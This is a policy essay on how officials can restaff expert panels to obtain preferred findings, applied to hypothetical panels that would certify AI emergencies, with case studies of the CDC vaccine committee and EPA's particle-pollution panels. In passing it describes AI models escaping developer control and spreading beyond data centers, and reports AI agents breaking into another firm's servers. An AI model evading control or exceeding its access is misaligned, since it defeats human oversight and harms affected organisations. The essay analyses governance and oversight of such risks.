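# Restaffing Expert Panels to Get a Preferred Finding: The Risk for Panels That Would Certify AI Emergencies

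## What an AI certifying panel would do, and why its membership matters

Governments often hold powers in reserve until someone formally finds that an emergency exists. For artificial intelligence, the power might be to order a company to switch off a model, the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. The finding might be that the model has escaped its developer's control and could cause mass harm. A government could leave that finding to a certifying panel, a group of experts who formally find that an AI emergency does or does not exist. Either finding is called a certification, and it determines whether the government can use its emergency powers.

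Such a panel is vulnerable because whoever appoints its members may also be able to dismiss them. An official who dislikes the panel's likely finding can create a different majority by replacing all or most of the members or changing the rules on who may sit. This is called reconstitution, and US officials have done it to science panels on vaccines and air pollution. Nobody has done it to an AI certifying panel, because no such panel exists in US law. The evidence about the risk therefore comes from other fields, and it applies to AI only as far as the situations are alike.

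### What the panel would certify

A statute would first have to define the emergency. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) sets the threshold for a catastrophe at the scale of a major natural disaster, meaning at least dozens of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. It describes two ways a model could cause that much harm. The model could give malicious people the knowledge to build weapons of mass destruction, or it could evade its creators' control and gather resources on its own. Specialists call the second case loss of control, and *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) argues for emergency protocols specific to it.

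*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) gives one example of these powers: shutting down a data center that is running a rogue AI. A shutdown is fairly simple while the system is in a few data centers but much harder once it has spread to personal computers, so if the panel certifies an emergency late, the power it unlocks may have little effect.

The panel would make a factual finding on whether a model is outside its developer's control, how much harm it could do, and how soon. Whether to shut the model down is a separate question, since hospitals may depend on it and a foreign rival may not stop its own. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a single national effort to build artificial general intelligence, makes roughly the same distinction. Its safety board, with powers from Congress, would rule on whether training a model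 or using it inside the project is technically safe, but would have no say over geopolitical strategy.

"Could cause mass harm" is a statement about probability, and somebody has to decide how high a probability counts. A legislature can take part of that choice away from the panel's members by fixing grades of alarm beforehand. Japan does this for earthquakes. Its Cabinet Office describes a scheme with a standing Nankai Trough Earthquake Assessment Committee, in which an unusual signal leads to a "megathrust earthquake alert", a separate "attention" notice, or neither. Seismologists can base such grades on long instrument records. Nobody has a comparable record of AI systems escaping control, so members of an AI panel would rely more on their own judgment in each case, and who they were would matter more.

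### Why a designer would turn to experts

The United States has already had the kind of dispute a panel might settle. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes Claude, to bar foreign nationals from its two most powerful models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

The two sides disagreed about the facts. Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described a way around the model's safeguards that was serious enough to make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic replied that the technique had turned up a handful of minor, already known flaws that other companies' public models could also find. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.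 The Pentagon had already blacklisted the company, which was fighting that decision in court, so outsiders had no good way to tell whether the government was responding to a danger or punishing the company. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that the government never disclosed a specific national-security finding. Full access returned on July 1, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the technique.

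Neither party was well placed to judge, because the officials might have had a grudge and the company had a product to sell. Developers left to judge for themselves also make mistakes. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI staff who looked into a security alert on June 27, 2026 decided that a test could go on, and the company's AI agents later broke into another firm's servers.

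Days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for something closer to a panel. Rozenshtein quotes him calling for the government to have the power to block models that pose unacceptable risks "in light of third-party assessment", with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Congress has reasoned similarly about other subjects. The Congressional Research Service's *Creating a Federal Advisory Committee in the Executive Branch* lists the hope of taking a controversial decision out of "a highly charged political arena" among the reasons for setting up a committee.

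Perez divides any power to stop a machine into four questions: what the technology allows, who may order the stop, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts. A certifying panel is one way to settle the last two, and it leaves the order itself to an official. US law on AI currently settles none of the four, on Perez's reading, and no AI-specific statute or executive order gives anyone the power to halt a running system.

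### Advice and binding findings

The US government body most like a certifying panel is the advisory committee, which has outside members and advises an agency or the President but has no power to decide. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, counted 1,021 such committees in fiscal year 2023, 58% of them required by statute. The 1972 act covers groups that the President or an agency sets up or controls, if at least one member is not a federal employee, so it would not cover a panel of only government scientists. Congress can also exempt a committee by name.

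Under FACA, an agency must file a charter stating a committee's mission and duties before the committee meets. Copies go to Congress and to the General Services Administration (GSA), which oversees the committee system. A charter lapses after two years unless the agency justifies a renewal or another law sets a different term, as GSA's *An overview* explains. An agency can therefore end some committees by letting their charters lapse.

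The system is most vulnerable when members are appointed. The appointing authority varies with the statute, order or agency decision behind the committee, but often the head of the agency that will receive the advice also chooses who gives it. FACA's main check on that choice is its requirement that the membership be fairly balanced in points of view and in the functions the committee performs. For many committees that agencies set up at their own discretion, GSA also asks for a written plan showing how the agency will achieve this balance. Both parts of the requirement would be hard to apply to an AI panel. Researchers disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and it is not settled whether the right expert on a runaway model is a machine-learning researcher, a network security engineer or someone who runs data centers.

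FACA also requires open meetings, announced in advance, and public records. According to ACUS's *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, the exceptions are those in the Government in the Sunshine Act, a general open-meetings law whose exemptions include classified information and trade secrets. Evidence about a dangerous model would usually be one or the other. An AI panel would therefore do much of its work in closed meetings, and the public would have to judge its findings largely by who sat on it.

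Finally, a FACA committee only advises. Federal officials make the final determination and can reject its advice. A case outside the United States, the World Health Organization's handling of monkeypox in 2022, shows how much that matters. In June, the WHO's emergency committee recommended against declaring an international emergency, and the WHO accepted the advice, which drew wide criticism from epidemiologists, according to EATG's *WHO chief declares monkeypox an international emergency*, a copy of a *Science* report. In July, the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, reconvened the committee for a seven-hour meeting. It split again, with nine against and six in favor, according to Reuters' *WHO’s Tedros acted as tie-breaker to break disagreement over Monkeypox designation* (2022), and Tedros declared the emergency anyway. No WHO head had previously declared an emergency without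 the committee's consensus, according to DW's *Monkeypox* (2022).

If the vote had been binding, there would have been no declaration. The health-law scholar Lawrence Gostin thought it "crystal clear" that the outbreak met the criteria, but nine members of the committee disagreed. Replacing two of the nine with people who agreed with the six members in favor would have made the vote eight to seven for a declaration.

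Congress can also give a committee's advice legal force by referring to it in other statutes, without changing the committee's own powers. The US vaccine committee, whose members the health secretary dismissed all at once in June 2025, is formally advisory. Yet the Affordable Care Act requires insurers to pay in full for vaccines that have the committee's recommendation in effect, and the rules for Medicaid and veterans' care also refer to the committee. In *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, federal judge Murphy (2026) relied on these links in holding that the government probably could not change the vaccine schedule without the committee. An AI panel's findings could likewise have legal force even if its charter calls it advisory, so one would also have to check how other laws use them.

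### False alarms and missed emergencies

Suppose that Congress creates a panel of fifteen members. A cabinet secretary may order a developer to suspend a model for 45 days, but only after a majority of the panel, eight members, has certified that an AI emergency exists. Each further order requires another vote. The panel is hypothetical, but its numbers are realistic. Fifteen people voted on monkeypox, and the vaccine committee had fifteen members in March 2026, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee*. Provisional orders would also last 45 days under a bill now before Congress, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, though that bill would leave the finding to the Secretary of Commerce.

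In this design, the secretary can issue an order only if the panel certifies an emergency, but is not required to issue one if it does.

Officials have more reason to control a panel's membership when more depends on its findings. An official can ignore unwelcome advice and suffer only some embarrassment, but if a panel can block an order, the official has to persuade its members, give up, or get new members. In US financial regulation, a council of regulators can designate a financial firm as a danger to the whole system, which brings stricter supervision. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that the council tightened its framework for these designations in 2023 and that a 2026 proposal would undo part of the change, and takes this as a sign that even mature systems of this kind follow political cycles. The comparison is loose because the council consists mainly of serving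 officials, who can be expected to change course after an election, while a panel of outside experts is meant to avoid such shifts.

Officials may push the panel toward either of two errors. An official who seeks the emergency powers, perhaps to punish a company or help its competitor, wants a false alarm, in which the panel certifies an emergency that does not exist. An official who does not want to act, perhaps because a shutdown would frighten the markets or stall the government's own AI projects, wants a missed emergency, in which the panel refuses or fails to certify one that does exist. Perez illustrates both errors with the stop button on an escalator. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston walked past a man caught in the steps for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he later died. But when anyone may press the button, someone can also stop the escalator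 for no reason, and a sudden stop can injure riders.

In the fifteen-member example, a secretary who wants the power needs the panel to certify an emergency, but one who would rather do nothing can decline to issue the order whatever the panel finds, and may see no need to change its membership. Stacking the panel to prevent a certification becomes worthwhile when a public certification would make inaction look reckless, or when the person who appoints the members is not the person who signs the order. It becomes very attractive if the statute requires officials to act on a certification, so a legislature that adds this duty to prevent inaction also gives them a new reason to interfere with the panel.

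Something similar happens with the voting rule. If certification takes eight votes out of fifteen, an official needs eight compliant members to guarantee a false alarm and eight to guarantee a missed emergency. If Congress worries about abuse of the powers and raises the threshold to ten, forcing a "yes" takes ten compliant members, but forcing a "no" takes only six. In general, if a panel has *n* members and needs *k* votes to certify, it takes *k* compliant members to force a "yes" and *n* − *k* + 1 to force a "no". The two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, which is sixteen here, so any change to the threshold that makes one error harder to force makes the other easier by the same number of members.

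Other safeguards have a similar problem. A clause that lets the secretary act alone if the panel fails to meet within two days would guard against a missed emergency, but it would also give a secretary who wants to declare a false emergency a reason to keep the panel from meeting.

How to strike the balance depends partly on whether a needless shutdown or a missed emergency would do more harm. A needless shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, a risk that California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers consider, as Perez notes. On the danger of missing an emergency, Perez argues that courts and agencies are weakest when a catastrophe unfolds too fast for anyone to build a record. The 45-day limit caps the harm from an order that should never have been issued, but it does not cap the harm from a missed emergency. Its value also depends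 on the panel's next vote, and a secretary who has already put eight compliant members on the panel can go back to the same eight on day 45.

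## How the CDC vaccine committee was replaced in 2025

On June 9, 2025, US Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), the outside experts who advise the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines. He named the first replacements two days later. By the end of the year, the new members had voted to change federal advice on flu, COVID-19 and hepatitis B vaccines. The secretary in the fifteen-member example might be tempted to do much the same, though Kennedy gave other reasons for replacing the members, some of which can be checked.

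### Why the committee's votes mattered in law

ACIP's votes work somewhat like certifications because the rules for private insurance and for Medicaid, the public program for people on low incomes, refer to its advice. The link is tightest in Vaccines for Children, a federal program that provides free vaccines to nearly half of American children, according to Georgetown CCF's *New ACIP Charter Signals Possible Change in Priorities for Committee* (2026). The committee draws up the program's list of vaccines. The health secretary "shall use" that list when buying them, according to CDC's *Amendment to the Charter of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*.

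Private insurance involves one more step. The insurers' duty to pay begins only after the director of CDC has adopted the committee's recommendation.

In August 2025 Kennedy warned doctors that a 1986 law would not shield them from liability for recommendations that depart from CDC's list. When the government's lawyers argued that the schedule was only a set of recommendations, Murphy, the judge in the medical groups' lawsuit over the changes, quoted this warning in response.

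Whoever controlled the majority on ACIP had considerable influence over which vaccines insurers paid for and the government bought. The comparison with an AI panel is imperfect, because ACIP sets standing policy and can take months, while an AI panel might have only a day or two to decide.

### The dismissals and the new members

Joining the committee used to take about two years. According to Murphy, CDC emailed a call for candidates to about 30 liaison organizations, mostly medical and public health societies, and to past members and academic centers. Applicants sent in letters of recommendation and forms about their financial interests, and a steering committee reviewed them in depth. This screening shaped the list of names the secretary was likely to see, but he made the final choice and could ignore the list.

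Kennedy ignored it. He took office on February 13, 2025, so his search for new members lasted less than four months even if he began that day. Murphy found that the department published no call for nominations and bypassed the committee's year-round application process. Kennedy had promised senators at his confirmation hearing that he would not change the committee, according to CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access*.

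Kennedy dismissed the committee's members about two weeks before its June 25 to 27 meeting, where it was due to discuss COVID-19 vaccines (CIDRAP, *Kennedy removes all ACIP members, eyes replacements*). He kept the meeting date and named eight new members. He appointed five more in mid-September, days before the next important meeting, and others in January 2026. The last two appointments, on February 27, left the committee with fifteen of a possible nineteen members.

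Of those fifteen, Murphy counted six with any meaningful experience of vaccines, "even under the most generous reading". The others included experts in other fields, among them a psychiatrist, an emergency physician and a transplant surgeon with more than 120 published papers. An AI panel could also lack relevant expertise even if all its members were respected in their own fields, since a distinguished roboticist or economist may know little about how a model escapes from a data center.

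Kennedy also changed who prepared the evidence. ACIP's working groups review the studies and draft the wording that the full committee votes on. People from the medical societies had long sat on these groups until Kennedy removed them in the summer of 2025, calling their organizations "special interest groups".

### Was the old committee in the pay of industry?

Kennedy mainly justified the dismissals by citing conflicts of interest. In the newspaper article announcing them, quoted in ACSH's *Radical Transparency or Spin?*, he cited a 2000 House investigation that found the committee's conflict rules were weakly enforced. He said the problem persisted and that most of the members had received substantial funding from drug companies. In a statement reported by Fox News, he said the new committee would no longer be a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas".

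This claim about money can be checked against members' financial disclosures, which CDC has published going back to 2000. *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees* (Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie, 2025) used them to calculate the share of voting members who reported a financial conflict at each of 99 meetings. The yearly average fell from 42.8% at the start of the period to 5.0% by 2024. From 2016 on it was 6.2%, or slightly less than one person per meeting, since about fourteen people voted at a typical meeting. The most common conflict was research funding. Conflicts involving a member's personal finances, such as consulting fees or shares, were below 1%.

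The figures rely on members' own disclosures, so they miss any payments members hid. They may also overstate conflicts, because some members probably listed past relationships that no longer counted. Still, members would have had to hide a great many conflicts for the true figure to be "most" rather than 5%. Lurie concluded in CIDRAP's *Despite RFK Jr claims, conflicts of interest among federal vaccine advisers* that Kennedy is right that conflicts matter but wrong that they are present at substantial levels. Kennedy's description fits the committee of 2000 much better than the one he dismissed.

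Kennedy had also said that 97% of the committee's members had conflicts of interest. Kanter and colleagues note that he cited the 2000 House report, which dealt with a single vaccine. Think Global Health traces a related claim, about omissions on members' disclosure forms, to an audit of forms that members across all of CDC's advisory bodies filed in 2007.

Even if some members had real conflicts of interest, Kennedy did not need to replace the whole committee. Under the rules in CDC's *Conflicts of Interest Disclosures of ACIP Members*, a member with a stake in a vaccine must sit out discussions and votes on that vaccine, its direct competitors, and the same company's other products. Kennedy could have tightened those rules or removed only the members who had conflicts. The replacements had interests of their own. Two had served as paid witnesses in lawsuits against vaccine manufacturers,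 according to *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), a report by the Senate Finance Committee's Democratic minority staff. Kennedy denied that this was a financial conflict.

Kennedy also gave another reason, which has had less attention. *RFK Jr. Removes All 17 Members of Vaccine Advisory Committee* (Mitchell, 2025) quotes him as writing that, without the removals, the Trump administration would have had to wait until 2028 to choose most of the committee. That reason would apply even if none of the 17 members had ever taken money from a drug company.

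The health department said that the Biden administration had appointed all 17 members, 13 of them in 2024, according to Good Morning America. The complaint is fair, because members serve overlapping terms of up to four years, which should give each administration a steady share of the seats. If 13 of 17 terms begin in one year, the outgoing government has in effect chosen the majority for most of its successor's time in office. That is a reason to spread out the appointments, but Kennedy instead chose the whole committee himself.

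### What the new committee voted for

The first important vote, in June 2025, was on thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative in some flu vaccines. The agenda included a talk by Lyn Redwood, a former head of Children's Health Defense, the anti-vaccine group that Kennedy founded. Redwood argued that thimerosal causes autism, a claim that CDC research contradicts, News From The States reported. The committee voted that flu vaccines for children, pregnant women and other adults should no longer contain thimerosal.

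In September the committee moved COVID-19 vaccines from "routine" to "shared clinical decision-making", which means that vaccination is no longer the default and doctor and patient decide case by case. At the same meeting it recommended against giving children under four the combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, and put off a vote on hepatitis B, according to Lee (2025), in *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here’s What to Know*.

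The old advice was that every newborn should get a first dose of hepatitis B vaccine at birth. In December, the new committee voted eight to three to recommend leaving that decision to individual parents when the mother had tested negative for the virus. CDC wrote the thimerosal, COVID-19 and hepatitis B recommendations into its schedules.

### The director who would not promise

Replacing the committee did not give Kennedy full control of the outcome, because its recommendations still needed the CDC director's approval. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist whom the Senate had just confirmed, became director on July 31, 2025, and lost the job on August 27.

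Monarez gave her account to a Senate committee on September 17, in *Testimony from Dr. Susan Coller Monarez* (2025). On the morning of August 25, she wrote, Kennedy demanded that she promise to approve all of the vaccine committee's future recommendations, whatever the evidence showed. He also told her to fire the career officials responsible for vaccine policy, and to resign if she would not do both. She replied that she could not approve recommendations before seeing the evidence. She believed this refusal was the real reason she was fired.

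Kennedy had already denied this under questioning on September 4, in exchanges that Senate Finance Committee Minority Staff reproduce from the transcript. Asked whether Monarez was lying, he answered "Yes, sir". He said he had told her to resign because she said no when he asked whether she was a trustworthy person. Later in the hearing, though, he agreed that they had discussed her approval of the committee's advice. He said she had told him she was not going to sign, and he had told her he did not want her "to have a rule" against signing. He also admitted demanding that she fire career scientists.

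These requests differ because asking an official not to reject everything is reasonable, while asking her to accept everything makes her approval worthless. Kennedy said that witnesses attended every conversation, and confirmed that his deputy, Jim O'Neill, was one of them at a meeting with Monarez. It is hard to be sure whose version is right, though the firing itself is not in dispute. Kennedy at first flatly denied Monarez's account, and his later partial concession makes it more believable.

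Kennedy then made his deputy, O'Neill, the acting director of CDC. Whatever had happened between Kennedy and Monarez, someone who already worked for Kennedy now decided whether to adopt the committee's advice. Anyone who requires a second approval for an AI panel's findings should therefore ask who can fire the approver.

### New evidence or new members?

The committee changed its advice on hepatitis B within six months after its members were replaced. The timing alone doesn't prove that the new members caused the change, since committees also change their advice when new studies appear.

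IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) describes the old committee's set framework, in which members weighed a vaccine's benefits and harms along with factors such as cost, feasibility and acceptability. This sometimes led them to recommend shared decision-making, which leaves the choice to doctors and patients. They did so for the human papillomavirus vaccine in adults aged 27 to 45 because they found that costs were high and benefits varied from person to person. Before 2025, CDC had used this category for only four vaccines, in each case for specific age groups with certain risks.

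The new members seem to have worked differently on hepatitis B. Kevin Ault, a professor of obstetrics and former ACIP member, told CIDRAP that dozens of studies exist on the birth dose of the vaccine and that the committee focused on a single one, which supported Kennedy's view that the shot is unsafe. Ault is a critic, and this is one person's account of the meeting. If he is right, the committee considered a narrower range of evidence than before, and new research is unlikely to be the reason its advice changed.

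COVID-19 vaccines offer a cleaner test because Kennedy settled on much of the policy before he appointed any of the members who later recommended it. On May 27, 2025, while the old members were still serving, he ordered CDC to stop recommending the vaccine for pregnant women and healthy children. He did not consult the committee. CDC removed the recommendation for pregnant women and moved children to shared decision-making. In September the new members voted for shared decision-making for both children and adults. The main professional societies for pediatricians and obstetricians had access to the same studies and continued to recommend COVID-19 vaccines.

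However, the members did not vote as a bloc. Three of Kennedy's appointees opposed the hepatitis B change, and the committee had already postponed it once. The old framework also left room for values, so a member who puts more weight on parental choice could read the same studies and honestly reach different advice. The change would then still result from the new membership, but no one would have misread the science.

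Nobody can rerun the December vote with the old members, but the most likely explanation is that the change in advice came mainly from the new members and little from new evidence. Murphy did not settle the question, because he ruled on how Kennedy had chosen the committee and not on the merits of its votes. The question would be harder to answer for an AI panel. Ault could point to published research that the committee had passed over, but a panel judging a new model over a weekend would have no such research.

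### The memo that went around the committee

On December 5, 2025, the day CDC announced the hepatitis B vote, President Trump told the health department to "fast track" a comparison of the US childhood schedule with those of other countries. On January 5, 2026, O'Neill cut the number of vaccines recommended as routine for children from seventeen to eleven in a department memo. The vaccines against rotavirus and flu moved to shared decision-making, and those against RSV and dengue were now recommended only for children at high risk.

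O'Neill acted on recommendations from the heads of three other health agencies, none of whom had a role at CDC or on ACIP at the time. He also cited talks with officials in Japan, Germany and Denmark. The assessment behind the memo relied partly on the committee's September and December votes, but the committee was not involved in the other changes.

By this time Kennedy had chosen every member of ACIP, but his department still bypassed it. Murphy found no explanation in the record beyond the president's instruction. Perhaps even a friendly committee was too slow, since it has to meet in public and had already postponed one vote. An official who has restaffed a panel may still prefer to act without it. A law that requires an AI panel's certification before officials can use emergency powers would therefore also have to block other ways of getting those powers.

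### Rewriting the rules on who may sit

In March 2026 a court order blocked the new appointments and the new schedule. Kennedy signed the committee's revised charter on March 31. The charter was due for its two-year renewal, and a department spokesman said the process was routine, according to Neergaard (2026), in *The Trump administration just updated rules for CDC's vaccine advisory panel*.

The committee's new charter made many more people eligible to serve. The old one drew members from authorities on immunization and public health, or people with expertise in using, researching or assessing vaccines. The new one also admitted people knowledgeable in medicine generally, toxicology, data science, health economics or "recovery from serious vaccine injuries", as quoted in NTD's *RFK Jr. Updates Guidelines for CDC Vaccine Advisory Panel* (2026). Members needed only one of these kinds of expertise,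 so on a plain reading almost any experienced doctor would qualify. HealthDay reported that Dorit Reiss, a law professor who follows vaccine policy, thought the wording suggested that the department had some of the earlier appointees in mind.

Under the revised charter, the committee also had to look for gaps in vaccine safety research, and it no longer had a set number of meetings per year. The charter gave non-voting seats to four more organizations. Georgetown CCF calls two of them, the Independent Medical Alliance and Physicians for Informed Consent, leading players in the anti-vaccine movement.

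In May, CDC announced in the Federal Register (2026) that this charter had lapsed because the agency missed a deadline for public notice, and that it was re-establishing the committee. Under the June charter, which no longer lists specialties, members "shall collectively represent a balanced range" of scientific, clinical and public health expertise (quoted in AONL, *HHS releases new charter for vaccine committee*).

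That wording is looser than the April text in one respect, though it sounds milder. An outsider could check each member against the old charter's standard, which is roughly what Murphy did. A standard for the group as a whole is harder to fail, because no single appointment breaches it. CIDRAP's *State of U.S. Vaccine Policy* (2026) similarly argues that the wording is vague enough to let Kennedy try again with new appointments, and he keeps the final say over who sits on the committee. In November 2026 the department was taking nominations for new members, with a deadline of December 31.

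## How changes of membership affected advice on air pollution

The 2019 review of the US limit on fine-particle pollution is closer to an experiment than the vaccine committee case. An official committee and a group of experts whom the government had dismissed reviewed the same draft assessment about two months apart, and they gave different advice about the limit.

The disputed number is the annual limit on PM2.5, particles no more than 2.5 micrometers across, which come from sources such as wildfires, engines and factories. They can cause heart attacks and aggravate asthma (Vargas 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set the first limit in 1997, at an annual average of 15 micrograms per cubic meter of air, the unit for all the limits below. It lowered the limit to 12 in December 2012 (Weinhold 2013, *New Primary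 Standard Set for Fine Particulate Matter*). The national average had fallen to 7.6 by about 2020, so the dispute over 12 mattered most in places with dirtier air than average.

### Seven seats and a larger panel

The Clean Air Act requires EPA's administrator to set a limit that protects public health with an adequate margin of safety, without considering the cost of meeting it. The Act also requires an independent scientific committee to review the evidence and recommend any changes, which the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC) has done since the early 1980s. The administrator appoints CASAC's seven members, who must include a physician, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and someone representing state air pollution agencies, according to EPA's *Review of the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Particulate Matter* (2020).

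CASAC only advises, but courts give its advice a lot of weight. One lawyer, writing on Mondaq, even calls agreement with CASAC "both a necessary and sufficient condition" for an EPA rule to survive in court.

CASAC has only seven members to review long scientific documents. Samet, a former member, testified to Congress about one draft science assessment of almost 1,900 pages. For about four decades, EPA therefore added outside specialists on the pollutant under review, according to a 2018 letter from former members of the CASAC Particulate Matter Review Panel. The Act guarantees the seven seats but not the extra panel, so an administrator could dismiss most of the experts without changing the committee Congress created.

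### Two panels and one draft

On October 10, 2018, Andrew Wheeler, then EPA's acting administrator, disbanded the particle pollution panel by press release in the middle of its review. He appointed new members to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee at around the same time. In 2017, EPA had already barred scientists who held its research grants from serving on its advisory committees.

Two of Wheeler's own appointees objected. Mark Frampton, a retired lung specialist, wrote that EPA should bring the panel back "immediately", and Tim Lewis of the Army Corps of Engineers also wanted to keep it, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Air Pollution*. CASAC later asked for the panel's return, but Wheeler refused, according to the Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on the Draft EPA Policy Assessment of Particulate Matter* (2019). He gave the committee a pool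 of consultants instead.

*Uncharted Territory*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, quotes an April 2019 letter in which the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC) told EPA Administrator Andrew Wheeler that it "did not reach consensus" on whether fine particle pollution (PM2.5) causes early death. Earlier committees had accepted that it does.

That September, EPA's staff issued a draft policy assessment, which sets out options for the limit based on the science. The draft recommended a tighter annual limit. On October 10 and 11, 2019, a year after their dismissal, 20 of the disbanded panel's original 26 members met to review it, calling themselves the Independent Particulate Matter Review Panel. They worked unpaid and followed the usual rules on open meetings and ethics, according to the UNC School of Public Health, where one of them taught. The Union of Concerned Scientists'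 *The Experts Have Spoken* reports that they recommended an annual limit between 8 and 10, and a cut in the separate daily limit from 35 to between 25 and 30. Both ranges were tighter than those in the staff draft.

CASAC reviewed the same September draft, as EPA's *Notification of a Public Teleconference and Public Meeting* confirms, and sent its comments on December 16. Its members agreed that the daily limit should stay at 35. They split on the annual limit, which some wanted to keep at 12 and others wanted to change.

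EPA's summary of the advice does not include the number of members on each side. The best available count comes from a critic, Bachmann (2019), in *Written Comments of John Bachmann on the 11-13-10 Draft CASAC Report*. Bachmann had spent 33 years in EPA's air office and was commenting for the Environmental Protection Network, a group of mostly former EPA staff. By his account, only six members took part in the particle review, none of them an epidemiologist, and his arithmetic implies that five favored keeping the standard at 12 and one did not. But he was counting from a draft, and EPA's summary of the final advice uses the plural "members" for both sides, so the final split may have been closer.

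### A disagreement about proof

Much of the evidence on PM2.5 comes from cohort studies, which follow large groups of people for years and compare death rates in places with dirtier and cleaner air. Their weakness is that the places may differ in other ways too. Tony Cox, a consultant who chaired CASAC, thought that EPA was too quick to infer causation from such comparisons and wanted it to rely on newer statistical methods designed to isolate causes. He suggested excluding studies that had not controlled for temperature. According to a passage that Bachmann quotes, this would have removed many of the main North American studies of long-term exposure and death.

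Bachmann replied that researchers in 2000 had reanalyzed two of the most important cohort studies, adjusting for temperature, and found little if any change in the results. He also cited newer studies that the draft advice had treated as adding nothing important, in which average pollution was well below 12 micrograms per cubic meter. He conceded to Cox that it was reasonable to remind EPA that association and causation are different, and to insist that the agency spell out the uncertainty in its numerical estimates of risk.

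So the two sides disagreed less about what the studies reported than about how much proof EPA needed before it tightened the limit. Scientists often publish and testify on that question, so an appointing authority can roughly predict a panel's finding from its members' past work, and can get the finding it wants without asking anyone to be dishonest. The same would be true of an AI panel, and probably more so, since its members would have less evidence to go on.

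In December 2020 EPA kept both limits, citing "important uncertainties" about harm below them. CASAC's split over whether 12 was too high made this easier, because the administrator could point to members who agreed with him.

### The new committee and the limit of 9

President Biden's EPA administrator, Michael Regan, dismissed CASAC's members in 2021 and appointed seven people, including two of the dismissed Trump appointees, according to The Hill's *EPA announces new clean air advisors after firing Trump appointees*. The committee also got a particle panel again, this one with both former and new panelists, as Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on draft CASAC Comments ISA Supp and PA for PM* (2022) notes approvingly.

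The new panel sent its advice on March 18, 2022. CASAC now agreed unanimously that the annual limit of 12 did not protect public health. A majority supported a limit between 8 and 10, and a minority supported 10 to 11, according to H-GAC's *RAQPAC Notes* (2022), a summary by a regional planning body in Texas. In March 2024 EPA set the annual limit at 9. It left the daily limit at 35, although most of the panel had recommended 25 to 30.

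| Date | Who | Members taking part | Annual limit | Daily limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Independent Particulate Matter Review Panel | 20 | 8–10 | 25–30 |
| December 2019 | CASAC | 6, by Bachmann's count | Split between keeping 12 and changing it | Keep 35 |
| December 2020 | EPA (decision) | – | 12 | 35 |
| March 2022 | CASAC and its new particle panel | 7, plus added experts | Majority 8–10, minority 10–11 | Majority 25–30 |
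| March 2024 | EPA (decision) | – | 9 | 35 |

### How much of the difference came from the members?

The two groups that gave advice in late 2019 make the best comparison. They reviewed the same draft, so new research cannot explain why one recommended 8 to 10 while the other could not agree to move from 12. The most plausible explanation is the difference in their membership.

The two panels differed in more than their members' opinions. The independent panel was more than three times as large and included epidemiologists. CASAC also had to work through the equivalent of five documents on particles and ozone in about three months, by Bachmann's account. The same six people might have given different advice with more time and help from the usual specialists. This makes little practical difference to someone designing a panel, because Wheeler controlled the schedule and the specialists as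 well as the appointments. But protecting the members' seats is not enough if an official can still remove the specialists who help them.

The independent panel was not neutral either. Its members had lost their official role a year earlier and had already written to CASAC to object. They chose whether to take part, and nobody knows what the six who stayed away would have recommended. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that opposed the disbanding, hosted the meeting. Some panelists hoped judges would listen to them even if EPA did not, according to E&E News' *Panel touts tougher soot standards, hopes courts will help*.

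These are good reasons to discount the panel's advice somewhat. But the panelists' grievances probably don't explain the whole gap, because EPA's own staff had not been dismissed and their draft also recommended a lower annual limit.

The majority in 2022 chose exactly the range that the independent panel had chosen, but this is weaker evidence than a replication would be. Some of the same people may have been repeating their earlier view, and the 2022 panel had newer studies to read. According to *Assessing Adverse Health Effects of Long-Term Exposure to Low Levels*, large studies of American Medicare patients and of Canadians featured prominently in the update that EPA prepared for this review. Half of the people in the main Canadian group lived with average PM2.5 levels below 8, so researchers could look for harm in much cleaner air than most earlier studies had covered.

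Opponents of the limit of 9 see that update as part of the problem. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, filed for 25 states, calls it "an intentionally narrow review of a few limited studies" and argues that the process gave changing policy views too much weight. The states have a point about the risk, because an agency that picks both the reviewers and the studies can influence the answer in two ways.

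There is one small sign that evidence mattered as well as membership. If Bachmann's count of five to one was right, and both Trump appointees whom Regan brought back took part in 2019, at least one of them accepted 12 that year but agreed in 2022 that it was too high. New studies or discussion with a larger panel could explain that change of mind, but replacing members could not.

The 2019 comparison is decent evidence that restaffing a panel can change its finding when the evidence stays the same. It is much weaker evidence of how large the effect is, and it cannot show which panel was right.

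### The 2025 dismissals

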